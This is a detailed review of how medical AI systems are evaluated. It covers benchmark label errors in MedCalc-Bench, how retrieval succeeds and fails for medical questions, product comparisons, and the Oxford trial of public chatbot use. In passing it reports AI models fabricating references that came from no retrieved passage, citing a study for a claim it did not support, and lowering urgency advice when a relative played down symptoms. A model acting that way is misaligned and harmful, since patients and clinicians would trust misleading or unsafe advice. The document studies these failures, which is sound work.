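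The supplement prints a sample of the first step's output with two mistakes. Theood patient is a young man with hepatitis, and the output gives his pulse of 110 as his blood pressure. It also gives his bilirubin, a blood test of liver function, as "0.34 centimeters", which is the thickness of his gallbladder wall. This output only helped to shortlist notes, so these mistakes may never have reached an answer, but the same kind of mistake did reach other answers.

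### One misread blood test

One question asks for a man's anion gap, which helps doctors detect excess acid in the blood. The calculator subtracts chloride and bicarbonate from sodium, then corrects for albumin, a blood protein:

gap = 136 − 101 − 5 = 30

corrected gap = gap + 2.5 × (4.0 − albumin)

The note doesn't give his albumin. It does give his hemoglobin, 17.1 grams per deciliter, and the extracted data list that number as albumin:

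30 + 2.5 × (4.0 − 17.1) = −2.75

An albumin of 17.1 is physically impossible, since a normal value is around 4. With a normal albumin, the corrected gap would be 30, which fits the man's dangerously acidic blood (pH 6.95). The reference answer of −2.75 would suggest that he had no such problem.

The scoring rule accepts any answer within 5% of the reference, which here means about −2.6 to −2.9. To pass, a model has to make GPT-4's mistake or another with the same result, and a model that points out the missing albumin gets no credit.

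### The audit in three steps

In December 2025, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues at Stanford reported an audit of the original release in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*. They first gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each note, question and reference answer, along with the extracted values, and let it search the web for the scoring rules. The model reviewed every case five times, and the team flagged a case if at least four reviews found a clinically significant error. They flagged 279 of the 1,047 cases (26.6%), spread over 40 calculators.

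A physician then picked seven flagged cases from his own specialty and agreed with the criticism in all seven. This is weak support, because he had already read the model's argument and because seven out of seven is compatible with a true agreement rate as low as about 60%.

In the second step, Gemini saw only the note and the question and computed the answers from scratch, using web search and a tool for running code. It could also reply that the answer was unknown. The team accepted a new answer if at least four of five attempts agreed, or sometimes three if another came close.

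| Result of the recomputation | Cases | Cases that physicians then worked out |
|---|---|---|
| New answer within 5% of the original | 601 | 0 |
| New answer more than 5% away (220), or no answer possible (66) | 286 | 50 |
| The attempts didn't agree | 160 | 0 |

The 286 disputed cases make up 27.3% of the test set. Ye and colleagues find it reassuring that this is close to the 26.6% from the first step. However, the same model produced both figures, and similar totals can come from partly different cases.

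In the third step, three physicians worked out the answers to 50 disputed cases, with one physician per case. The new answer matched the physician's in 37 cases (74%), and the original answer matched in 10 (20%). This is strong evidence against the original answers, though by this standard the new ones were wrong in about a quarter of the cases.

If 80% of all 286 disputed answers are wrong, the test set has about 229 wrong answers, or 22%. With only 50 cases checked, the figure could plausibly be from 18% to 24%. The estimate may be too high, because the team sent physicians the cases with large disagreements, or too low, because it includes no errors from the other 761 cases. Ye and colleagues mention a separate clinician review that recommended removing only 10.3% of the test cases. That review otherwise accepted the original answers, which probably explains much of the difference.

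### Three kinds of error

The hemoglobin case is an extraction error, where the model took the wrong value from the note. In the second kind of error, the program applies the wrong rule. Ye and colleagues show a case in which the program for the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures how conscious a patient is, counted one feature twice.

The third kind is a question that has no answer for that patient. High blood sugar lowers measured sodium, and one calculator corrects for this. The benchmark applies that calculator to a woman whose blood sugar was 33, which is dangerously low. The arithmetic is right and lowers her sodium figure from 141 to 139.4, but she had no high blood sugar to correct for.

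Khandekar and colleagues' checkers verified the extracted values, a check that could reliably catch only the first kind of error. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, reviewed all 55 programs and reports more than 20 faults. In one, a misspelling ("liver_diease") removes the points for liver disease from every patient who has it. A physician could find every extracted value correct in such a case and still approve a wrong score.

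The count of 20 includes both bugs and choices about which formula to use. For instance, one fix replaces a liver score with its newer version, which changes the question as much as it corrects the answer. Krohn-Grimberghe worked alone and relied heavily on language models to find the faults, but anyone can easily confirm an error like a misspelled name in a program.

Some disputes have no single right answer. Ye and colleagues' physicians often couldn't tell whether a question referred to the patient's arrival, worst day or discharge. Guidelines also change. To compare opioid doses, doctors convert them to an equivalent dose of morphine. For methadone doses above 60 mg a day, the conversion factor was 12 in older US guidance, which some states still publish, and is 4.7 in current guidance. A daily dose of 70 mg is therefore equivalent to 840 mg of morphine under the older guidance and 329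 mg under the current guidance.

### Scores that depend on the version

The benchmark's makers have released several revisions since November 2025. In Ye and colleagues' tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62.6% on the original and 80.5% on version 1.2. The new version replaced about 70% of the test cases and their annotations, so better labels don't explain all of the rise. A buyer who compared one product's score on the original with another's on the revision could see an 18-point gap even if the underlying models were identical. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (October 2026) uses a corrected release and stresses evaluating models on one fixed version.

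The corrected data still has faults. Krohn-Grimberghe examined 58 answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking that were marked wrong on the "Verified" release and attributed 19 of the errors to the reference answers or the scoring.

Krohn-Grimberghe also argues that the test mostly measures whether a model remembers formulas. Adding the formula to the prompt raised the score of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model, from 51.9% to 81.5%. This is a good objection because doctors look formulas up. A hospital that wants to automate these calculations could use an ordinary calculator program for the arithmetic and test only whether the model finds the right values in the hospital's notes.

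### What wrong answers teach a model

Ye and colleagues also tested the effect of training on faulty labels. They trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the same 4,593 cases, one with the original answers and the other with the new ones.

They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries each question several times (eight, here) and training makes the better attempts more likely:

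credit for an attempt = its reward − average reward of the eight attempts

Most of the reward depends on matching the label. If the anion gap case were in the training set, an attempt that reached −2.75 would gain credit, and one that answered "unknown" would lose it.

| Cases used for testing | Trained on original answers | Trained on new answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cases with physicians' answers | 38.4% | 51.9% |
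| 887 cases with new answers | 62.6% | 71.4% |

Both copies had scored 28% on the physicians' cases before training. The first row is the fairer test, because the second scores both copies against the new answers, which favors the copy trained on answers made the same way. But the 13.5-point gap amounts to only about seven of the 50 cases. The margins of error that Ye and colleagues report, about 1.5 points either way, evidently describe how much the score varied late in training, not the uncertainty from testing so few cases. These were also disputed cases, where the two copies were most likely to differ.

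Part of the gain may come from learning when not to answer. About 6% of the new training labels were "unknown". The original labels always gave a number or a date, so the first copy never earned the main reward for answering "unknown" when a value was missing. This may be the flaw in the original labels that matters most for patients.

The effect was much smaller on MedQA and two later versions of MedCalc-Bench, where the copy trained on the new answers scored about one point higher on average.

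### What expert time costs

Doctors' time is expensive, which is one reason to have models draft the answers. *K-QA* (Manes, Ronn and colleagues, 2024) used a team of 12 doctors to answer 201 questions that patients had asked on K Health, an online medical service. Six doctors wrote the answers without help from language models, and an experienced physician reviewed them. This took about 400 hours and cost about $26,000, or about two hours and $130 per answer.

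The team used GPT-4 to help with the next step, splitting each answer into separate statements for grading. Six other doctors spent about 30 hours correcting its drafts, then 20 hours deciding which statements a good answer must include. They changed, removed or added statements in only 6.86% of cases.

That figure may be low because checking a draft against the doctors' own answer is easy. Deciding which statements are essential is harder. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), GPT-4o made that choice, and a medical student who labeled 293 statements from only seven questions agreed with it 80.9% of the time (a kappa of 0.554).

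Calculating a score takes less time than writing an answer. If a physician needed 15 minutes per case, going through MedCalc-Bench's test set once would take about 260 hours and cost about $17,000 at K-QA's rate. That is affordable for a benchmark that many developers use. The 10,053 training cases would cost about $163,000, and adding a second physician would double both costs.

### Drafts that clinicians filter

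Other projects have had clinicians judge every draft, or at least a sample, and the share that failed varies enormously.

| Dataset | Who drafted | Who checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-QA (statements only) | GPT-4, from doctors' answers | Six doctors | 7% changed |
| BRIE | Gemini 2.5 Pro, from patient records | Two physicians per item | 25% rejected |
| ClinicalBench | A program, from patient records | One physician, on 120 items | 56% defective |
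| RealMedQA | Medical students and a language model | Four medical students | 81% rejected |

These figures are not a ranking of the models. In 2024, Kell and colleagues held RealMedQA's guideline-based answers to a strict standard, and people had written some of the questions that failed. BRIE's answers came from the patient's own record, so a relevant answer was easier to produce.

*A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) describes BRIE, for which Gemini wrote 675 questions that a doctor might ask when admitting a patient. Physicians judged 83.7% of the questions clinically relevant and 73.3% naturally phrased, and they found 92.0% of the answers consistent with the patient's record and 89.8% complete. The team kept 508 question-answer pairs.

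The filter was lenient about answers, since a pair could stay even if one of its two physician reviewers found something missing, invented or irrelevant, as long as the other did not.

Cahoon and colleagues propose that once clinicians have validated the generator, it can produce new test questions without them. As evidence, they generated 1,000 questions from more recent admissions and found that one model recalled about as many of the reference facts (70%) as it had on the original set (73%). This shows that the new questions are about as hard, but it doesn't show that their reference answers are correct. The model also scored 73% on the full set of 675 questions, which included the quarter that had failed the physicians' review. Since including those questions didn't change the score, a similar score on the new set can't show whether many of its questions would also fail review.

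The idea is still useful because new questions can't have appeared in a model's training data. A hospital could use it safely enough if its clinicians checked a random sample of each batch.

Less checking can leave errors in the reference answers, as in *ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026). Its 400 questions cover details that are easy to confuse in hospital notes, such as whether a disease belongs to the patient or a relative. The reference answers began as automatic labels, and physicians corrected 54 of them. Stinard, an emergency physician, reports that an audit of 120 items found 56% of the automatic answers defective. The released set still includes eight answers that assign a relative's disease to the patient, which Stinard left in for transparency and plans to correct.

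Stinard also designed the system under test and warns about this conflict of interest. Two outside physicians therefore rated 100 of the items too. Agreement among the three raters was modest (kappa of 0.413), so the main result uses only 50 items on which the two outside physicians agreed. This removes Stinard's influence but excludes the cases on which physicians disagree. Physicians also disagreed often on HealthBench.

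A careful reference answer may be one of several good ones. Cahoon and colleagues looked for other reasonable interpretations of 100 BRIE questions, and physicians accepted at least one for 87 of them. Scoring each reply against the interpretation that suited it best raised average recall by 12 percentage points.

### Errors on which the models agree

Sending physicians to disputed cases is an efficient way to repair a dataset. In the MedCalc-Bench audit, about four in five of the disputed answers that physicians worked out were wrong. If they had gone through the test set in order, they would probably have spent most of their time confirming correct answers.

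But the method can't find an error that the original label and the new one share. GPT-4 and Gemini may both take a blood result from the wrong day, or a program and a website may both use an outdated formula. Running Gemini five times helps with random errors but doesn't correct a rule it misapplies every time, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge. A second model from another company would catch more of these errors, but not all.

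The original and recomputed answers are within 5% of each other in 601 of the 761 cases outside the disputed group. Ye and colleagues slightly overstate the agreement by reporting it for all 761, because the other 160 never received a new answer. Those 160 are probably the hardest cases in the test, and no physician worked them out in the final step.

The total number of errors is therefore:

errors ≈ 286 × 0.80 + 160 × *a* + 601 × *b*

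where *a* is the unknown share of wrong answers among the cases without agreement and *b* the share among the cases where the labels match. If *a* were 30% and *b* 5%, the test set would have about 307 errors, or 29%, instead of 229.

Random spot checks would measure both. Suppose physicians worked out 60 cases drawn at random from the 601. If they found no errors, *b* would very likely be below 5%, or at most about 30 hidden errors. If they found six, *b* would be around 10% and the matching labels would need a proper review. With two physicians per case and 15 minutes each, the check would take 30 hours and cost about $2,000.

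The physicians would have to work out each answer before seeing the label. In the MedQA audit, doctors' answers moved toward the answer key after they saw it, so a spot check that starts from the label could approve wrong labels.

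## Choosing what a model may look up: guidelines, journals and the open web

Guidelines change after a model's training ends, so even perfect training data go out of date. Retrieval avoids this problem by letting the model look up information when it answers. A well-chosen collection of sources makes answers easier to trace and update. It improves accuracy less reliably, because the search often finds the wrong passages and models often misuse the right ones.

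### From a document to a cited answer

Most retrieval systems work in five steps:

1. A program splits each document into passages, often of a few hundred words or fewer.
2. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. Many systems also index the words themselves.
3. The search program turns the question into numbers the same way and ranks the passages by how closely they match it.
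4. The program adds the top passages to the model's prompt.
5. The model writes an answer and cites the passages it says it used.

Programs commonly measure closeness by the angle between the two lists of numbers, *q* for the question and *p* for the passage:

similarity = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

A value of 1 means that the lists point in the same direction.

The quality of the sources depends on who chooses the collection, but any later step can keep the right passage from reaching the model. Suppose a hospital's collection includes an excellent guideline on ibuprofen. The son writes about a knee, "bp tablets" and a mother who pees a lot, while the passage he needs uses the terms ACE inhibitors (the group that includes lisinopril), diuretics and kidney injury, so the search may rank leaflets on knee pain higher. If the program split the guideline between a dose and the warning that follows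 it, the model may receive only the dose.

### One question, 102 handbooks

Even when every document comes from a respected hospital, the answer can depend on which document the search finds. Li, Padman and Krishnan (2026) measured this in *Same Question, Different Source, Different Answer*, using 102 patient handbooks from 23 US transplant centers. They collected 1,115 questions from patient forums, charities and hospital websites, and reworded them to protect privacy and make each one understandable on its own. The rewording probably made the questions easier than the patients' own messages. It is also unclear how many questions came from forums. Li and colleagues give the share as 25% in one place, but their list of sources shows 548 questions, or 49%, from Reddit and Mayo Clinic's forums.

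The system checked the 311 general questions against every handbook and the other 804 only against handbooks for the relevant organ, taking one handbook at a time. It gave short handbooks whole to Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. For longer ones, it combined four searches, by meaning, keywords, section text and headings, and passed on the best five passages. The model then answered from that handbook alone or replied that the handbook didn't cover the question.

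The same model compared the answers in pairs. In 78.9% of comparisons, at least one handbook had no answer. The model sorted most of the remaining 1.21 million pairs as follows:

| Relationship between the two answers | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compatible, with different details | 75.4% | One lists side effects, and the other also explains how to manage them |
| Different in a way that matters clinically | 12.9% | Exercise from 6 weeks after the transplant, or from 8–12 weeks |
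| Same advice | 7.1% | Both warn against grapefruit with tacrolimus, an anti-rejection drug |
| Directly opposed | Under 0.1% | One accepts living donors with an incompatible blood group, and the other doesn't |

Common subjects of disagreement were when to become pregnant after a transplant, how often to have blood tests and when to see a dentist.

The 12.9% figure is uncertain because the model performed worst on the "clinically different" category. Two people labeled 200 pairs and agreed on 146. The model matched their label on 87.7% of those 146, but this excludes the 54 pairs that people found hardest. For "clinically different", the model had an F1 score of 0.69 and wrongly included at least eight pairs. Those figures imply that people confirmed only about 50–60% of the pairs it put in this category, though this estimate is based on about 20 pairs. If the estimate is right, the true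 share is closer to 7%, plus any differences the model missed.

The totals are also hard to reconcile with the study's design, which allows at most about 1.9 million comparisons:

311 × 5,151 + 804 × 325 ≈ 1.86 million

The 102 handbooks form 5,151 possible pairs. No organ has more than 26 handbooks, which form 325 pairs. Li and colleagues report 5.73 million comparisons, close to what they would get by comparing every pair of handbooks on every question. The percentages may therefore include handbooks for the wrong organ.

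Some differences are also medically justified. A heart patient may need to wait longer than a kidney patient before exercising, and the general questions compare handbooks for both. But differences between organs can't explain most of the disagreement, because the disagreement rate was 14–19% within single organs and 17.5% for the general questions. Centers may also have local reasons for their advice. The two blood-group answers could both be right if each describes what its own center's surgeons do.

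Better searching revealed more disagreement. The share of comparisons with a missing answer was 13.6 percentage points lower than in an earlier version of the system, and the share of questions with at least one important difference was 15.9 points higher. The rate of important differences per pair did not rise, so the increase came mostly from having more answers to compare.

A transplant patient needs the advice of the center that treats her, but a search of all 102 handbooks may not return it. A benchmark with one reference answer per question can't detect this problem, because it would count either "6 weeks" or "8–12 weeks" as wrong even though each could be right for some patients.

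### What the search finds and what the model uses

*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* provides the most detailed evidence on where retrieval fails. Eighteen medical students and doctors made 80,482 judgments on 200 questions, half of them patient questions from K-QA and half exam practice questions. For each question, the search returned 16 passages from a collection of PubMed, textbooks, clinical guidelines and Wikipedia.

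The annotators counted a passage as relevant if it at least partly supported a fact that a good answer must include. This is a strict standard, since a passage could be useful without supporting a listed fact. Only 21.8% of the passages met it, and for 31% of the questions, none did. Together, the 16 passages covered an average of 40.7% of the necessary facts, and a search that misses more than half of them is a poor basis for an answer.

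The models then made poor use of what the search found:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant passages that the model cited | 48.5% | 27.4% |
| Cited passages that were relevant | 41.3% | 43.0% |
| References that came from no retrieved passage | 11.1% | 34.5% |
| Answers free of factual errors, without retrieval | 68.0% | 39.5% |
| Answers free of factual errors, with retrieval | 62.0% | 38.5% |

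In one case, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy for a question about whether poison ivy is contagious, and Llama used them. In another, GPT-4o called 400 mg the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a study that had used that dose but hadn't examined its safety. Checking only that the study existed would not have revealed the problem.

The drop in GPT-4o's accuracy was 12 answers in 200, and the annotators agreed less about factual errors than about anything else, so the size of the harm is uncertain. The pattern of omissions is more informative. When the search found support for a necessary fact and GPT-4o cited it, retrieval raised coverage of such facts from 63.7% to 66.8%. When the search found no support, GPT-4o's coverage fell from 58.1% to 56.4%, and Llama's from 46.7% to 39.4%. The models apparently left out facts that they would have included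 without the retrieved passages.

The researchers then tried two fixes. They had the model answer first and used its reasoning as the search query, and they trained a filter on the annotators' judgments to remove irrelevant passages. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of retrieval added to a model's accuracy, compared with no retrieval, on five sets of medical questions and a collection of cases published in the journal JAMA.

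| Model | Question sets, ordinary retrieval | Question sets, improved retrieval | JAMA cases, ordinary retrieval | JAMA cases, improved retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +2.1 | +6.6 | −0.3 | +5.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +0.7 | +2.6 | −0.7 | +3.5 |
| GPT-4o | +0.2 | +0.5 | −2.2 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.6 | −1.0 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

GPT-5.4, the newest of the four, did worse with either kind of retrieval than without it, although its one-point losses with the improved version could be chance. This is probably because a strong model already knows most of what textbooks contain, so the passages add little and can mislead it. The result supports Nourbakhsh and colleagues' suspicion that models limit what retrieval achieves more than sources do.

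But these tests mostly cover established knowledge, and retrieval is most useful for information that can't be in the model's training data, such as last month's guideline, a hospital's own rules or a patient's record. The mother's medication list and latest kidney test result would help the son more than a textbook would.

Restricting the collection to expert sources didn't help either. In further tests with the two Llama models, medical references alone lowered accuracy on the JAMA cases, as did Wikipedia alone. Only the full mixture improved results on every type of question.

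### Checking answers against European heart guidelines

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) used retrieval after the model had answered. GPT-5.4 answered 160 cardiology questions from memory. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, split each answer into claims, searched four European Society of Cardiology guidelines for passages relevant to each claim, and decided whether those passages supported or contradicted it. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the contradicted claims.

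The collection was unusually well curated. The team turned guidelines from 2021 to 2025 into 627 records, checked every table and figure by hand against the original, and recorded the exact location of each item. They also kept each recommendation with its official strength, because careless splitting can separate the two.

Even so, more than half of the checker's objections were wrong or debatable. The team reviewed all 606:

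- 284 claims (47%) really did contradict the guidelines.
- 235 (39%) agreed with the guidelines, and the checker had misjudged them.
- 50 (8%) were correct according to another source.
- 37 (6%) followed a different version of the guideline.

The checker probably also missed more errors than it caught. An internist judged 100 of the accepted claims without seeing the checker's verdicts, and the results imply about 452 wrong claims among the 14,274 that it accepted. The plausible range is wide, from 95 to 963. On the central estimate, the checker caught 39% of the errors:

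284 / (284 + 452) ≈ 0.39

Masimov and colleagues report that only 1.7% of the 1,920 final answers contained a genuine error. That figure is much too low, because it counts only errors the checker still objected to. The checker accepted an estimated 452 more, or about one for every four answers. Rewriting introduced 17 of the 49 genuine errors that the team counted in the final answers.

Most of the errors were small. One answer gave a threshold of 175 heartbeats a minute instead of the guideline's 170. Limiting the search to the right section of the right guideline helped a little, catching 47 of 59 distinct errors instead of 42. But the team knew the right section because they had written each question from it. A clinic would first have to work out which section a patient's question concerns.

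One internist did all the clinical review, so the study didn't measure how often a second doctor would have disagreed. But the study shows that a traceable source makes such a review possible, because the team could compare each objection with a specific table or paragraph and tell an outdated claim from an invented one.

### Rewriting journals as questions and answers

Journal articles are harder to search than guidelines because the useful finding may be buried among methods and statistics. *MIRIAD* (Zheng, Abdullah and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-3.5 to rewrite passages from 812,384 medical papers as 5.8 million questions with short answers, each linked to its source.

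On MedMCQA, Llama 3.1 8B scored 59.4% with these pairs, 55.9% with the same amount of text from the original papers and 56.1% with no retrieval. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 77.2%, 74.6% and 76.8% in the same three conditions, so for the stronger model, the rewritten text mainly avoided the drop in accuracy caused by the original text. With a different embedding model, the pairs gave neither model a real gain over no retrieval.

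The rewritten answers had not been peer reviewed, although the papers had. Five experts checked 168 of the pairs, about 0.003%. The 88.6% that Zheng and colleagues report for factual correctness is how often the experts and GPT-4 gave the same rating, not the share of answers that were correct. Even peer review doesn't guarantee accuracy, as the journal article that cited bixonimania showed.

The age of the source text is a more serious problem for patients, because 98.4% of it dates from 1970 to 2021. The collection therefore has almost nothing on recent treatments and may include advice that doctors have since abandoned. Answers are typically 60 to 80 words long, which leaves little room to explain which patients a study included or what later research found. A reader can check the linked paper, but a model that receives only the short answer can't.

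### Products built on medical literature

Doctors have long used subscription services such as UpToDate and DynaMed, which provide curated summaries. *Promise or Precaution* explains that OpenEvidence instead answers questions in ordinary language and cites the literature. The company itself estimates that 40% of physicians use OpenEvidence, but this figure does not measure accuracy. UpToDate now also has an AI product, Expert AI.

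In the main outside test, reported in *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The general models did better on 500 questions from MedQA and HealthBench, where three AI models graded the answers. They also did better on 100 questions based on real queries from physicians. Three physicians from a group of 12 rated each of those answers without knowing its source.

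The first result is weak, because the general models may have trained on the public questions. The second is more convincing. Two outside experts whom Spichak interviewed agreed, though one noted that physicians may prefer the general models' fluent style.

Both companies objected to the study. UpToDate criticized its small sample. Others can't reproduce the sample because the researchers released only some of the questions. OpenEvidence asked the journal to retract the study and alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest. It claimed that the researchers had asked for access to its system for a competing product and been refused. Oermann stands by the results and says the team disclosed its relevant interests.

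*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and came to the opposite conclusion. In this study, 149 physicians compared pairs of answers to 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence. The general models could search the web. On accuracy, physicians preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5 in 45% of comparisons and GPT-5.5 in 15%, and rated the two equal in the rest. OpenEvidence also beat Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

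This study was larger and matched physicians to questions in their specialty. The researchers have no affiliation with OpenEvidence, but the study wasn't fully independent because the company supplied the questions and ran the survey. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 1.2% completed the evaluation. Just over half of those who did had OpenEvidence accounts. The result was the same among physicians without accounts, though the margin was smaller.

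OpenEvidence had its largest lead on the quality of sources, but physicians in the main analysis saw the answers without their citations, so they must have judged the sources from the wording alone. Results were similar for another group who did see citations, which gives the finding some support, although citations can also reveal which product wrote an answer. Length also mattered, because every product did better on accuracy when its answer was the longer one, and GPT-5.5 usually gave the shorter answer.

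The source of the questions may explain part of the conflict. According to Feng and colleagues, the NYU questions came from an organization's ChatGPT system, while their own came from OpenEvidence. General models won on the NYU questions, and OpenEvidence won on those from its own users. Doctors may take different questions to each product, and developers improve their products on the questions their users ask. However, OpenEvidence also led on 187 HealthBench questions, by a smaller margin, so question choice isn't the whole explanation.

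Smaller tests with older models also conflict. In *Evaluating ChatGPT-4o and OpenEvidence for Structural Heart Disease Support*, ChatGPT-4o gave fully accurate answers about treating a heart valve 2.5 times as often as OpenEvidence, though the difference was barely statistically significant. In *Battle of the Bots*, OpenEvidence and Microsoft's Copilot performed best on 126 questions about bone and joint infections.

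None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the sources, because the products also differ in their models, instructions and style. A fair test would give one model the same questions twice, once with the licensed collection and once with the open web.

General chatbots miss much of the evidence that experts would use. In *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots 20 questions based on reviews from Cochrane, an organization that collects and assesses medical studies. On average, an answer cited 39.2% of the studies in the matching review. The average was 63.1% for ChatGPT, 37.0% for Claude and 17.3% for Gemini. A short answer doesn't need every study, so a low figure doesn't necessarily mean a bad answer, but the evidence a doctor sees depends heavily on which chatbot they use.

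### What a curated collection can guarantee

A hospital that controls its collection can make sure that every passage has a named source and a date. It can also keep outdated guidelines out of searches by deleting each one on the day a new one replaces it. But deletion doesn't change what the model learned in training, and many of the errors in the cardiology study look like imprecisely recalled thresholds or older versions of the guidelines.

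The hospital can't guarantee that the search will find the right passage, that the model will interpret it correctly or that the advice will fit the patient. It has to test these separately, by comparing the same model's answers with and without retrieval on its own patients' questions. It has to repeat the comparison whenever the model, the search program or the collection changes.

Keeping a record of the retrieved passages makes individual mistakes easier to find. If a chatbot tells a man that his mother can take ibuprofen, a pharmacist can check whether the search missed a warning about her other tablets or the model failed to use it. Adding more guidelines to the collection would fix neither fault, because the first needs a better search and the second a better model.

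## From test scores to people: the Oxford trial and studies in clinics

Even when a chatbot searches good sources and writes a correct answer, the person who asked may still do the wrong thing. Researchers at Oxford tested this by giving chatbots to members of the public. People who used one were no better at deciding where to seek care than people who didn't, and they were worse at naming what might be wrong. Assistants for clinicians have done better, but the largest randomized trial of one didn't find that more patients recovered.

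### How the Oxford trial worked

Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024 for the trial reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. *Nature Medicine* published the paper in February 2026, and a later *Publisher Correction* changed only the axis labels in one figure.

Three doctors wrote ten everyday scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the best response to each, using a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain each case. The researchers combined the four lists and counted an answer as correct if it named at least one condition on the combined list.

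The Oxford researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the web) or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the website of Britain's National Health Service. Each participant handled up to two scenarios, giving 600 answers per group.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
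| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Conversation with a participant mentions one | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer names one | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right level of care | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition, which implies that about 45% of its answers named one. It was also more likely to name the most serious possibilities. The four groups did about equally well at choosing the level of care. Overall, 43% of these answers were correct, compared with 20% for guessing. People in every group tended to underestimate the urgency.

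The gap between the models alone and the people using them is probably smaller than it looks. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched, so longer lists had an advantage. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, while a model asked for every relevant condition can easily name more. Comparing the people who used models with the control group is fairer because people wrote the answers in both groups.

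### Where the conversations failed

On average, 95% of the models' answers named a relevant condition when they saw the whole scenario, but only 69% of their conversations with participants mentioned one. The larger drop came afterward, since fewer than 34.5% of participants' final answers named a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 38.7% were correct, only slightly more than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

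Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message left out important facts, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. One person with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which did little to prompt answers about other causes.

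The models also made mistakes. In two cases, a model gave a correct suggestion and then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more detail. In another, a model told someone in Britain to call part of a US phone number and, in the same conversation, Australia's emergency number.

In the most worrying example, two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Only the person sent to emergency care had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, a classic sign of bleeding around the brain, so the difference in advice may not be the inconsistency that Bean and colleagues describe. A doctor would have asked how the headache started. Even without a sudden onset, the advice to lie down was unsafe, because the other symptoms can indicate meningitis.

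Doctors are trained to ask for missing facts, and that skill matters a great deal. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final one in 66 cases.

### What exam questions and simulated patients predicted

Bean and colleagues also tested the three models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. In 56 of 60 comparisons, the models scored higher on the exam questions than the people using them scored on the scenarios, and the two sets of scores were largely uncorrelated. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

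The lack of correlation is less certain than the size of the gap. Only six of the questions were about tinnitus and ten about bleeding around the brain, so one question could change a topic's score by 10 to 17 percentage points. That much noise could hide a modest correlation.

Simulated patients have to hold a conversation, but they did much better than people. The researchers had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations, with instructions to use plain language and keep its messages short. It named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time.

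Results from simulated patients were also a poor guide to which scenarios people would find hard. With GPT-4o as the assistant, if simulated patients chose the right level of care 30 percentage points more often in one scenario than in another, people did so only about 10 points more often. For naming conditions, the two groups' results were unrelated. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients chose the right level of care either every time or never, whereas people given the same scenario varied. A developer who tested only with simulated patients would have overestimated the chatbot and might have tried to improve the wrong conversations.

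### Old models and pretend symptoms

All three models are now old, and later ones may ask better questions. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would probably score higher on benchmarks but say it is unclear whether people using them would do better. The participants were healthy people acting out a scenario for £2.25. Someone in real pain might describe it more fully, or might be too frightened to read a long reply.

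*CARE-Bench* (2026) summarizes a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues of ChatGPT Health, a newer consumer tool from OpenAI. The tool recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could manage at home. In borderline cases, its advice changed significantly, mostly toward less urgent care, when a friend or relative played down the symptoms. The study used written cases, so the errors can't be blamed on patients who forgot to mention something. It didn't measure what people would have done with the advice.

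### Checking an exam against hospital records

Alaa and colleagues argue that a benchmark needs the same scrutiny as a psychological test. Nobody can measure depression directly, so psychologists check whether a questionnaire's scores predict something observable, such as a psychiatrist's diagnosis. They also check whether its questions cover all the main symptoms, and whether differences in scores reflect differences in depression rather than something else. Passing these checks is evidence of construct validity.

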